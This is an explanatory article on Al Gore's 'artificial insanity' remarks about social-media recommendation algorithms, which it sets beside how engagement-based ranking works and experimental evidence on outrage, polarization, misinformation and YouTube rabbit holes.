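# Al Gore's "artificial insanity" speeches on social-media recommendation algorithms

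## What did Al Gore say, and when?

Al Gore, the former US vice president, uses the term "artificial insanity" for the false and conspiratorial beliefs that people pick up on social media. He blames recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees. He says they steer people toward ever narrower material until they see mostly views they already hold, and that people who stay there long enough come to believe things that are plainly untrue.

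Gore used the phrase "artificial insanity" in at least three interviews, in June 2023, December 2023 and January 2024, with nearly the same wording each time. He was still speaking about AI and democracy in spring 2026, but the phrase does not appear in the text of his main 2025 speech on the subject or in press reports of his 2026 appearances.

Gore, a Democrat from Tennessee, was elected to the House of Representatives in 1976 and the Senate in 1984, and was vice president under Bill Clinton from 1993 to 2001. He lost the disputed presidential election of 2000 and has since worked mainly on climate change. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the UN's panel of climate scientists. He founded the Climate Reality Project, which trains campaigners, and co-founded Climate TRACE, a coalition that uses AI to trace greenhouse gases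 to the plants and ships that emit them.

Gore criticizes the algorithms, but he likes the technology in general and invests in it. In 2004 he co-founded Generation Investment Management, a firm that invests in companies it considers sustainable. Two interviewers in 2023 put its assets at around $30 billion, and Gore corrected both to $45 billion. In 2026, Worth magazine counted roughly 30 AI-related companies in which the firm holds stakes. HumanX's speaker profile that year, *Al Gore*, also lists him as a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. His link to the internet goes back much further. In Fortune's *Al Gore uses a Hiroshima analogy to explain why every day feels* (2023), the transcript of a conference interview, the journalist Jessica Mathews introduces him with the old joke that he created the internet, then seriously credits him with helping to bring computers into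 government and widen access to the network.

### What a feed does

A social-media service has far more posts than a person could read, so it has to choose which to show. The simplest method is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Alternatively, software can rank posts by engagement, meaning measurable activity such as clicks, likes, replies, reshares and viewing time.

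In rough outline, engagement-based ranking software starts by gathering a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and often some from strangers. It estimates how likely the user is to click on each post, reply to it or watch it to the end, based on what this user and similar users have done before. It combines those estimates into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. What the user does next becomes data for later rankings.

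Suppose the software predicts that a user will reply to a cousin's holiday photo one time in a hundred, and to an angry post about an election one time in ten. A chronological feed puts the newer post first, regardless of these predictions. A feed that ranks by expected replies puts the angry post first, although no employee picked it and the user never asked for it. The technology critic Tristan Harris, interviewed in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially, But Our Wisdom*, calls this an "engagement-based design paradigm" and considers it the fundamental problem with information online.

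In the passages below, Gore uses "algorithms" to mean software of this kind. He has not always used the word critically. In an interview with Walter Isaacson after COP27, the UN climate conference of November 2022, he spoke with delight about the algorithms Climate TRACE runs on satellite data (PBS, 2022, broadcast 27 December). He mentioned no other algorithms, and social media did not come up.

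### June 2023: the earliest known use

The phrase appears about six months later on *Ground Truths*, the cardiologist Eric Topol's podcast. The transcript, Topol's *Al Gore*, is undated, but two remarks place the recording in about mid-June 2023. Gore says he was in New York "last week", the day after the worst of the smoke from Canada's wildfires, and on 10 July the Fortune interviewers said the city's skies had been orange "a month ago".

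Topol had asked whether AI would make climate change worse or better. Gore answered "both", then mentioned people who argue that AI's present dangers deserve attention before talk of extinction. As an example, he said AI-driven algorithms on social media "are causing tremendous harm right now". He added that these were not necessarily generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images.

Gore then said that people fall down rabbit holes online because of these algorithms and the "tracking of confidential information about what people are looking at". He compared the rabbit holes to pitcher plants, carnivorous plants that trap insects in a slippery-sided cup, with the echo chamber at the bottom. Once people have been in there long enough, he said, "those who are feeding the information to you" use a weapon that he called "a new form of AI, not artificial intelligence, artificial insanity".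 He said this leaves people "utterly convinced of completely ridiculous and provably false conclusions" and ready to act on them in the real world.

Gore's remark about tracking is the closest he comes in these interviews to saying that feeds reflect people's own biases back to them. He says that the software tracks what users look at and what interests them, but he doesn't explicitly draw that conclusion.

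Gore did not yet use the phrase "artificial insanity" in every speech. On 10 July he spoke to technology executives at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference in Deer Valley, Utah, and the phrase does not appear in the transcript. The talk was about clean energy and investment, and Gore used the word "insane" to describe the heat that greenhouse gases trap.

### December 2023: COP28

The best-known version comes from COP28, the UN climate conference in Dubai, where the journalist Akshat Rathi interviewed Gore on stage at the Bloomberg Green summit on 5 December 2023. The speech is sometimes dated 6 December, when Driscoll, Rathi and Boyd (2023) published the transcript in *Al Gore Plans to Break Petrostates' Stranglehold on Climate Progress*. The earlier date fits Rathi's remark, in the backstage part of the recording, that it is day six of the conference, which opened on 30 November. Governing,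 a magazine about state and local government, also credits its quotation from the event to a 5 December report in The Hill.

Most of the conversation concerned oil-producing states and the rules of climate negotiations. Social media came in through a question about American politics: what would it take to fix the country's democratic crisis, so that the United States could be a credible partner on climate under any president? Gore began with history. The institutions of representative democracy, he said, date from the age of print, and the moves to broadcasting and then to the internet and social media upset balances that had made them work. Self-government needs a shared base of knowledge to reason from, and autocrats want to override what he called "the authority of knowledge". (He illustrated this with "Hitler's book, The Triumph of the Will", which is in fact the title of Leni Riefenstahl's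 propaganda film.)

Gore then said that social media "is dominated by algorithms that pull people down these rabbit holes". He again compared the rabbit holes to pitcher plants. He compared the algorithms to the AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle notorious for its use in American mass shootings, and said that they "ought to be banned". He again placed the echo chamber at the bottom of the rabbit hole, and said that for anyone who spends too much time there, "what's weaponized is another form of AI, not artificial intelligence, artificial insanity". He added "I'm serious" twice. He also gave an example, which he had not done in the Topol interview, saying that "QAnon is just the best known version of artificial insanity." QAnon is the American conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump fights a secret ring of child abusers among the powerful. Gore finished by calling "these devices" the enemies of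 self-government and of democracy.

Rathi answered that tackling climate change might be easier than fixing democracy. Gore thought that tackling climate change could help fix democracy. If people could again agree on a base of accepted knowledge to deal with the climate, he said, that would be the path to a "restoration of sanity and self governance".

Two transcripts of Bloomberg Green's episode *Al Gore plans to break the petrostate stranglehold on climate progress* (2023) differ slightly. In Bloomberg's text, which software and human editors produced together, Gore calls the algorithms "the digital equivalent of AR-15". The automatic transcript has the plural, "AR-15s", as does Governing, and this is better English and probably what he said. After Gore says he has tried to understand the causes of the democracy crisis, the automatic transcript also keeps his next words, "They are many",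 which Bloomberg's text omits.

That aside affects how much weight to give the passage. Gore presented feeds as one of several causes of democracy's problems, though the one with the most memorable name, and the lines about rabbit holes sound like a complete explanation only when quoted alone. A few minutes earlier in the same interview, he had blamed inequality, saying that when most income goes to the very top and the middle class sees no real rise for 45 years, people vote for "some demagogic populist authoritarian". Backstage he added a third cause, the deliberate distortion of public debate by powerful companies, with the tobacco industry as his model.

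The magazine *Governing* later presented the AR-15 line as a comment on children's use of social media, but in his answer on stage, Gore talked about citizens and self-government and did not mention children online.

### January 2024: Davos

Gore, a member of the World Economic Forum's board of trustees, said it again the following month at the forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who hosts the television programme *GZERO World*, was interviewing him about the coming US election.

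The exact words come from *Al Gore*, a short clip that GZERO Media, the programme's publisher, released before the broadcast. Gore says the algorithms "suck people down proverbial rabbit holes", which are "more like the pitcher plants with slippery sides". He places the echo chamber at the bottom and says that people who dwell there long enough "become vulnerable to a new kind of AI": "Not artificial intelligence, but artificial insanity".

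The transcript of the full podcast from 27 January, GZERO Media's *Al Gore's take on American democracy, climate action, and "artificial insanity"* (2024), has the phrase in its title but not in the conversation, probably because the line was cut in editing. The podcast does include the surrounding argument. Gore points out that misinformation and disinformation had just reached first place on the forum's yearly list of threats, and says that they undermine "the authority of knowledge", an expression he had also used in Dubai. At Davos he also repeats his earlier qualification that the authoritarian wave has "many other causes".

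The three versions are plainly one prepared passage, with the rabbit hole, the pitcher plant, the echo chamber and the pun always in the same order. Only the account of who does the harm changes. In June 2023, Gore described the people feeding information to the user as wielding the weapon. In Dubai, he said something "is weaponized" without saying by whom. At Davos, he dropped the weapon and said only that people become vulnerable. Propagandists exploiting a captive audience are a different problem from software that does damage without them. Gore has never said which he means, and he may well mean both.

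In the three interviews, Gore neither credits anyone else for the phrase nor claims it as his own. His earliest documented use of it is from June 2023, but that doesn't show that he coined it. The joke changes only one word of "artificial intelligence," so others could easily have made it before him.

### 2025 and 2026: the same worry without the phrase

On 21 April 2025 Gore opened San Francisco Climate Week with a speech about truth and power. The published text, *Remarks by Former Vice President Al Gore at San Francisco Climate Week* (Gore, 2025), mentions neither social media nor algorithms. Gore criticizes the fossil fuel industry and the Trump administration, which he accuses of trying to create its "own preferred version of reality". He quotes the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who described the first step of Germany's descent into Nazism as "the conversion of all questions of truth into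 questions of power". Gore had raised the same "authority of knowledge" theme in Dubai, but there he blamed social media feeds rather than a government.

A year later Gore spoke about AI again at HumanX, an AI industry conference in San Francisco. The programme entry, *What We Choose to Hyper-Scale*, lists the session for the evening of 6 April 2026 and its topics as energy, climate, labor and self-governance. He appeared with Topol, who had recorded the phrase "artificial insanity" in 2023. In Worth's report of the event, Gore calls AI "the most consequential technology ever" and worries about what it will do in an information environment that already favors whoever can pay for persuasion, citing the number of public relations agents for every journalist. The report doesn't include "artificial insanity", but it isn't a transcript, so Gore may have used the phrase.

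Gore's Nashville interviews of 1 May 2026 are less relevant to the subject. He was in the city for a Climate Reality Project training weekend and told reporters that the climate crisis could not be solved without addressing the democracy crisis. He described the underlying problem to Nashville Scene as "the deterioration in the democratic process and the degradation of the democratic discourse". Degraded discourse could include social media, but the causes he named were money in politics and the capture of government by donors. In Inside Climate News' *20 Years After 'An Inconvenient Truth,' Al Gore Grapples With the (Big)*, from the same day, he objects to the new limits on majority-minority voting districts in the South. His comments on AI in that article concern the electricity its data centers use, which he considered a cause for "deep concern, but not panic".

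## How is a feed supposed to produce "artificial insanity"?

Gore has never laid his case out as a formal argument. The fullest version is his answer on stage in Dubai, which takes about three minutes in the transcript by Driscoll and colleagues. Put in order, it has seven steps:

1. People who govern themselves need a shared body of knowledge to reason from.
2. Print supported that, and Americans designed their democratic institutions in an age of print.
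3. Broadcasting, and then the internet and social media, upset the balance.
4. Recommendation algorithms pull people down rabbit holes.
5. At the bottom of the rabbit hole is an echo chamber.
6. People who spend too long in the echo chamber come to hold beliefs such as QAnon.
7. Once shared knowledge has lost its authority, autocrats can put their own will in its place.

Researchers can directly test only the middle of Gore's argument, that recommendation algorithms lead people to false beliefs. His claims about the effects of print and television are for historians to assess. No experiment will settle whether self-government needs shared knowledge, because that is partly a question about what democracy is. Gore states all of these claims with the same confidence, and his only evidence is the example of QAnon.

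He also never says how many people he has in mind. A feed could lead a few thousand users to QAnon and leave everyone else's shared knowledge intact. His conclusion about democracy follows only if the trapped group is large or a small group does a lot of damage.

### *The Assault on Reason*

The claims about print and broadcasting are much older than the pun. Gore wrote his college thesis on how television affected the balance of power between the branches of government. In his 2007 book *The Assault on Reason*, he mostly blamed television for the declining role of facts and logic in American politics. In an excerpt published in Time magazine, he objected that viewers "receive, but they cannot send". Candidates have to buy airtime to reach them, so donors gain influence.

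Gore illustrated the point with a story from his own 1984 Senate race. His advisers predicted that if he ran a certain advertisement, his opponent answered it as expected, and he then paid to air a response, his lead would grow by 8.5% in three weeks. It grew by exactly that much. Gore was pleased to be winning, but he concluded that the consent of the governed was, at least to some degree, for sale.

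Gore told Lizza in *Al Gore's New Theory*, a May 2007 New Republic interview, that the country crossed a threshold in 1962, when more Americans began to get their information from television than from newspapers. He also conceded that there was "never a golden age" in which reason alone ruled, and that technology doesn't decide everything, because a lot depends on how people react to it. The Dubai answer includes neither concession, and it describes algorithms pulling people down with hardly any reaction on their part.

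In the book, Gore placed great hope in the internet, which he called "a platform, in other words, for reason", because it cost individuals little to join and let them answer back. He feared that the telephone and cable companies running the broadband networks would use them to control content. He wanted people to stay free to choose what they read, whichever company connected them.

He was still hopeful ten years later, though less so. His website's page for the new edition, *The Assault on Reason* (2017), lists fake news among the things that have degraded the public sphere. But in an NPR interview, transcribed in WEAA's *In The Age Of Fake News And Alternative Facts* (2017), Gore said the internet was in "a Wild West phase" and that free speech would eventually prove self-correcting. His interviewer, Audie Cornish, objected that social media had the same profit motive as broadcasters. Gore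 answered that the internet's architecture was different because individuals could join the conversation, and that people had made the same complaints about the early printing press.

By 2023 Gore had stopped giving that answer, and he doesn't explain why in any of the three "artificial insanity" interviews. His old complaint about television doesn't apply to social media, which lets almost everyone speak, so the fault now has to lie in how companies sort what everyone posts. He also needs a reason to think the chaos of social media won't pass, if print was chaotic for decades before it supported democracy. Ranking could be that reason, because it can rearrange a feed each time someone opens it, which printers never did with a reader's pamphlets.

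### The formula Gore leaves out

Gore says that algorithms pull people down, but he doesn't say how. Companies tune their feeds to raise things like session length and return visits because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explains, these represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

The ranking itself is mostly multiplication and addition. The software multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight that the company has set, then adds up the results:

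score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Take an invented feed that counts likes, replies and reshares, with one calm post and one angry post competing for the top place:

| Action | Weight | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Angry post: probability | Angry post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
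| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Reshare | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Score | | | 0.20 | | 0.69 |

The angry post scores more than three times as high as the calm one, even though the user is less likely to like it. If the company changed only the weights, to count only likes, the calm post would score higher for the same user, 0.05 to 0.04.

The invented weights are close to real ones. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X, formerly Twitter, published the working weights for its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply 5, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the table. Copying a post's link counts forty times as much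 as a like.

JOPR explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not totals of what other people have done, so they don't mean that one reply gives a post as much reach as ten likes. X gives rare actions larger weights partly because they are rare. Without a large weight, replies would barely affect the order. A large weight on replies therefore doesn't prove that a company wants arguments, even if it leads to them.

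Companies also keep changing the weights. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the formula Twitter published in 2023 counted a like as half a retweet and a reply that the original author answered as 75 retweets. The formula apparently ignored how long people paused on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that this was a good choice, because people stop to look at trash they would never share. The August 2026 weights do include viewing time, at 0.004 per second.

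By December 2026 the points for a like had risen to 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model. He also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies and may give them no points for the replies it predicts. Without its reply points, the angry post in the table scores 0.19 and loses.

### From one click to a rabbit hole

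A rabbit hole forms only when the feed changes in response to what the user does, returning the user's own leanings. If the user replies to the angry post, the software has more evidence that this person replies to posts of that kind, so it raises its estimate of the chance of a reply to the next one, say from 0.05 to 0.08. With the weights unchanged, the next angry post scores 0.99 instead of 0.69, while the calm post stays at 0.20. On X, according to JOPR, recent activity also affects which few thousand posts the software considers, so some calm posts may never be scored.

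It returns behavior, though, which isn't the same as opinion. A furious reply to an opponent counts as a reply, just as a friendly one to an ally does. A feed that works this way could fill up with the other side's worst posts, which is nearly the opposite of an echo chamber. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) describes a study that found something like this on X. In WHYY's *Echo Chambers*, the computer scientist Ed Felten argues that both sides end up in "angry echo chambers" anyway, because each sees whatever riles it up. He may be right, but Gore's argument depends on people no longer hearing from anyone who might correct them, and the formula doesn't guarantee that.

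False beliefs can also spread without ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes spread by algorithm from spread by subscription or through networks of users, and notes that not every worrying effect involves an algorithm. Gore's own example, QAnon, complicates his argument because it began on 4chan, an anonymous message board with no personalized feed. Recommendation algorithms didn't create QAnon, though they may have helped it grow.

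### Pitcher plants and rifles

In GZERO Media's clip from Davos, Gore says that pitcher plants are a better comparison for feeds than rabbit holes, presumably because a rabbit can leave its hole the way it came in. An insect enters a pitcher plant for the nectar, slips and can't climb back out. By this comparison, people go into a feed for something they enjoy, with no plan to go deep, and then find it much harder to leave.

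The insect comparison is right about the easy entry, because a user doesn't have to search for anything. The hard exit is more doubtful. People can close the app or press "not interested", which X now weights at −55.72, by Mick's count, compared with 0.708 for a like. X's code also contains adjustments that work against narrowing. JOPR found that posts from strangers keep only 75% of their score, that an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5%, and that a later stage penalizes posts that are too similar to each other.

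However, a person has to want to get out, and someone absorbed in QAnon probably doesn't. A feed may also trap people more slowly, by shaping views that remain after they leave it. In an experiment on X that Nature Asia (2026) summarizes, switching people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one barely changed their views.

Gore makes a stronger claim when he compares the algorithms to the AR-15. He faults the product itself, whereas defenders of the rifle usually blame the person who fires it. He considers the product too dangerous for general use, which is a far more natural argument for a ban than for advice to users. He had another reason to connect the algorithms with the rifle. At Davos he told GZERO Media that most Americans want to ban assault weapons and that disinformation and fake grassroots campaigns had kept Congress from doing it.

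But the comparison assumes what Gore has to show, because the effect of feeds on belief is in dispute, while nobody disputes that rifle fire kills people. The danger of a ranking formula also depends on its settings. The formula that ranks the angry post first in the table would rank the calm post first if the company changed two numbers. On X, the formula also pushes down posts that a viewer is likely to report.

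### Is the insanity in the software or in the people?

Gore calls QAnon the best-known version of artificial insanity. QAnon isn't a program, so this makes sense only if the term means a set of beliefs, even though his pun, "another form of AI", suggests software. His Davos wording also fits this meaning, since he describes people becoming vulnerable to artificial insanity, as they might to an illness, after a long time in the echo chamber.

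The term is best read as a name for the effect. Gore uses "insanity" to describe ordinary people who come to believe absurd things, not as a diagnosis. "Artificial" matters more to the argument because it implies that somebody or something manufactured the belief, and that the person wouldn't have reached it alone. Using the term means assuming this claim about cause. But people already drawn to conspiracy theories may seek out the material themselves, in which case the feed is responding to their existing interests.

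Gore's claim is harder to test because he says that people have to stay in the echo chamber "long enough" but doesn't say how long. Anyone who spends years there and stays sensible could still be said not to have stayed long enough. A ban would end artificial insanity if the term meant the software, but if it means a set of beliefs, a ban might slow the supply of new believers without changing the minds of existing ones.

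### Who gains

Gore links false belief to autocracy through *The Triumph of the Will*, the Riefenstahl film that he mistook for a book by Hitler. He asks what the will triumphs over, and answers that one thing is "the authority of knowledge". The mistake doesn't affect his argument, which relies only on the title. He explains the mechanism more fully in his 2007 book. In the first chapter, which ABC News published in part as *Excerpt*, he writes that fear often shuts down reason and can tempt people to give up their freedom to a demagogue who promises strength and security. That could happen with or without a recommendation algorithm, and he was writing mainly about the age of television.

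Gore's climate examples don't depend on feeds either. Backstage in Dubai, he said that the public relations firms behind the tobacco industry's fake doctors were now advising ExxonMobil, Saudi Arabia and the team running COP28. At Davos, he cited a new $100 million advertising campaign by the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade group. In his 2025 speech, he called the industry's talk of "climate realism" denial in disguise. All of this is paid persuasion by companies with an obvious interest. Feeds may spread it further, but he doesn't explain how the algorithms and the paid persuasion are connected.

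The same goes for the number he used at HumanX in 2026. According to Worth, he said that the United States now has six publicists for every journalist. Green's *Six to One* traces the ratio to Muck Rack, a public relations software company that calculated it from US labor statistics. Muck Rack found just under five publicists per reporter in 2016 and 6.2 per journalist in 2021. Gore's figure is therefore about right for 2021, though he presented it as current in 2026. Part of the rise comes from the loss of newsroom jobs, which fell by 26% between 2008 and 2020, according to a Pew Research Center finding that Green cites. The ratio doesn't measure how much of the publicists' work is false or how much of it reaches anyone's feed.

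## Do recommendation algorithms do what Gore says?

Gore talks about falsehood, rabbit holes and echo chambers. Critics of engagement-based ranking usually also say that it amplifies outrage and makes political opponents dislike each other. Experiments have tested these two claims more directly than any of Gore's.

A feed full of angry posts proves little by itself, because the user may follow angry people. Useful tests compare the feed with an alternative, such as a chronological feed, a feed reordered by researchers, or the videos a person would have picked without recommendations. Many of the results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 SD a medium one and 0.8 SD a large one.

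### Outrage

The case against the algorithms is strongest on outrage. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets and asked the person to rate every tweet.

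The tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt angrier after reading the selected tweets (0.27 SD) and thought a little worse of those opponents (0.17 SD).

The ratings don't support the idea that Twitter was giving people the political tweets they wanted. Users liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD, although they liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD.

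The audit's main limit is that it measured feelings just after each tweet, and those may fade within the hour. The volunteers were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Facebook's ranking may have had a similar effect. Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election campaign (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). On Facebook, those users saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs.

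### Polarization

Angry posts in a feed don't necessarily change what people think of each other. Researchers often measure affective polarization, or dislike of the opposing side, with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

For several years, the leading result came from Guess and colleagues, who assigned users chronological feeds for three months and detected no change in polarization, although the users spent much less time on the platforms. Later experiments on X made it harder to interpret this result, which had seemed to count against Gore's theory.

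In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks of summer 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random. As mentioned earlier, leaving the algorithmic feed barely changed people's views. But those who switched to it from the chronological feed moved 0.12 SD to the right on a combined index of opinions about policy and current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Affective polarization didn't change.

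The researchers think the effect ran only one way because the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. Someone who leaves the algorithmic feed still follows those accounts and sees their posts. If they are right, experiments that only switch an algorithm off will miss much of what it did earlier, and the 2020 null result is less informative than it seemed. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Gore's pitcher plant.

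But only about 1,200 of the participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may react differently from other users. The researchers also relied on most participants' own reports that they stayed on the assigned feed. And a small shift to the right in people's opinions is far less extreme than believing in QAnon.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did shift affective polarization. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X in summer 2024 and used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. They pushed these posts far down one group's feed, which cut exposure by 91%, and added more to another group's feed, which raised exposure by 23%. After a week, the group with fewer hostile posts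 felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than its control group did, and the group with more felt 2.5 degrees colder than its control group. Both estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for the warming is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

This experiment tested the researchers' ranking, not X's own. It shows that the order of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, but it can't show how much X's ranking had already affected those feelings. The two X results are compatible because removing nine in ten hostile posts is a much stronger treatment than switching to a chronological feed, which still shows any hostile posts from accounts the user follows.

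The longest of these field tests, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It involved 9,386 people and compared a control group with five groups whose Facebook, X and Reddit feeds were changed for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One of the new rankings promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from credible sources. Across all five groups, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of that narrowing came from people feeling less warmly toward their own party.

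The researchers compare the 1.5 degrees to about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. That sounds impressive mainly because polarization rises only about 0.6 degrees a year. Support for partisan violence didn't change. The researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, and most people scroll on phones, so a change to the whole platform might have a larger effect.

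### Falsehood

Falsehood is the claim that matters most to Gore's argument, and it has the thinnest evidence.

In the 2020 experiment, Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds showed people more content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram. This suggests that Meta's ranking was reducing such content, which seems to contradict Gore. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. The original paper hadn't taken these changes into account, so for part of the study it compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that had less untrustworthy content than usual.

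Science, which had published the original paper, ran the criticism with an editorial and a response from the original team, Courthouse News reported. Anthony Paik, one of the critics, told the outlet that companies can reduce misinformation by changing their algorithms "but may not have financial incentives to do so". The objection is a good one, but it only removes a result that counted against Gore and doesn't supply one in his favor. It also suggests that ranking can either increase or reduce misinformation.

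Facebook's later history fits that view. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), reactions to posts from 40 news organizations fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, and low-quality sources had especially large declines. When Facebook reversed course in early 2025, low-quality sources gained the most reactions. The data end in mid-February 2025, and they count reactions, which are a poor measure of what people believe.

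In the best recent test of ranking itself, a simulation described in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt X's 2023 ranking software and ran it on 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. They judged each tweet's credibility by the websites it linked to. Replies made up 33% of the engagement with an average low-credibility tweet, compared with 46% for a high-credibility tweet with the same total engagement. Because X adds up points for expected likes, retweets and replies, a tweet with few expected replies can make up for them with expected likes and retweets, which helps low-credibility tweets.

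In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce this advantage and sometimes increased it. Holding a tweet back until the software predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce it. So changing two numbers, which put the calm post on top in the earlier example, may do nothing about falsehood.

Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, though many replies on X show little of it. Their labels cover only 2.2% of the tweets. The formula may favor low-credibility tweets, but on the real platform, the average low-credibility tweet in their test sample got about a third as many views as the average high-credibility one.

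None of this work shows that ranking makes people believe false things. The closest evidence is about news. In another simulation, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 AI agents acted as users. They engaged more with verified news when it was moved up the feed than when extra news was added. But when Stray and colleagues added credible news to real people's feeds for months, those people did no better on questions about the news.

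### Rabbit holes

Most research on rabbit holes concerns YouTube, and the early findings supported Gore. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) counted seven studies of pathways to extremist videos, six of which implicated the recommendations. It was difficult, however, to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from what viewers already wanted to watch.

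*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos the person had watched. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations.

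The accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the people they copied. The baseline gap was between 0.016 and 0.047, depending on which recommendations the account followed, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap widened with each far-right video in the person's history, so the recommendations moderated viewing most for the people Gore worries about most. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, although a few stayed on the homepage after 90.

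These findings apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm and said it had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Nobody can rerun the experiment on the older algorithm, so Gore's claim could be true of that version even if it is false of the current one. The viewing histories also came only from desktop computers.

An audit with a different design did find a tiny drift toward the extremes. Haroon and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained automated accounts on partisan videos and then followed YouTube's suggestions step by step. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the suggestions were already strongly partisan at the start and moved only from +0.77 to +0.79 for the most right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to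 −0.79 for the most left-wing.

Research on real viewers also suggests that people choose to watch extremist channels. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a study by Chen and colleagues that tracked the web browsing of a national sample. Few people watched extremist channels, and those who did tended to subscribe to them already and to hold hostile views about women. A recommendation could still have first introduced them to the channels, which is where Gore's account begins.

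The evidence that Twitter's algorithm pulls users toward the extremes is also weak. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment on about two million users in which the algorithm favored right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones but showed no sign of favoring extreme groups.

### QAnon

None of these experiments tested whether recommendations turn people into QAnon believers. Haroon and colleagues counted QAnon channels as problematic, but only as one of ten categories.

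The most direct evidence comes from inside Facebook. In 2019 a company researcher set up a test account for an invented conservative mother, and within days Facebook was recommending QAnon groups to it, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. This supports Gore's claim because the account hadn't sought out QAnon. But the test covered only one account and didn't measure how many people joined the groups Facebook recommended or came to believe in QAnon.

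People also seem to keep seeking out such material after a platform closes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research finding that the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social network, barely reduced overall consumption of conspiratorial content because users found it elsewhere. Recommendations probably introduced some people to QAnon, but nobody has shown that they account for most of its following.

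### Echo chambers without an algorithm

People may build echo chambers for themselves. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed showed fewer tweets from the other political side.

X's ranking could even widen the range of political views people saw. Among Democrats in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts made up 9.3% of political posts in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Facebook's ranking seems to have narrowed that range, since users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences when given chronological feeds. Yet in a companion experiment that Stray and colleagues describe, showing Facebook users less from like-minded sources did not change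 their polarization.

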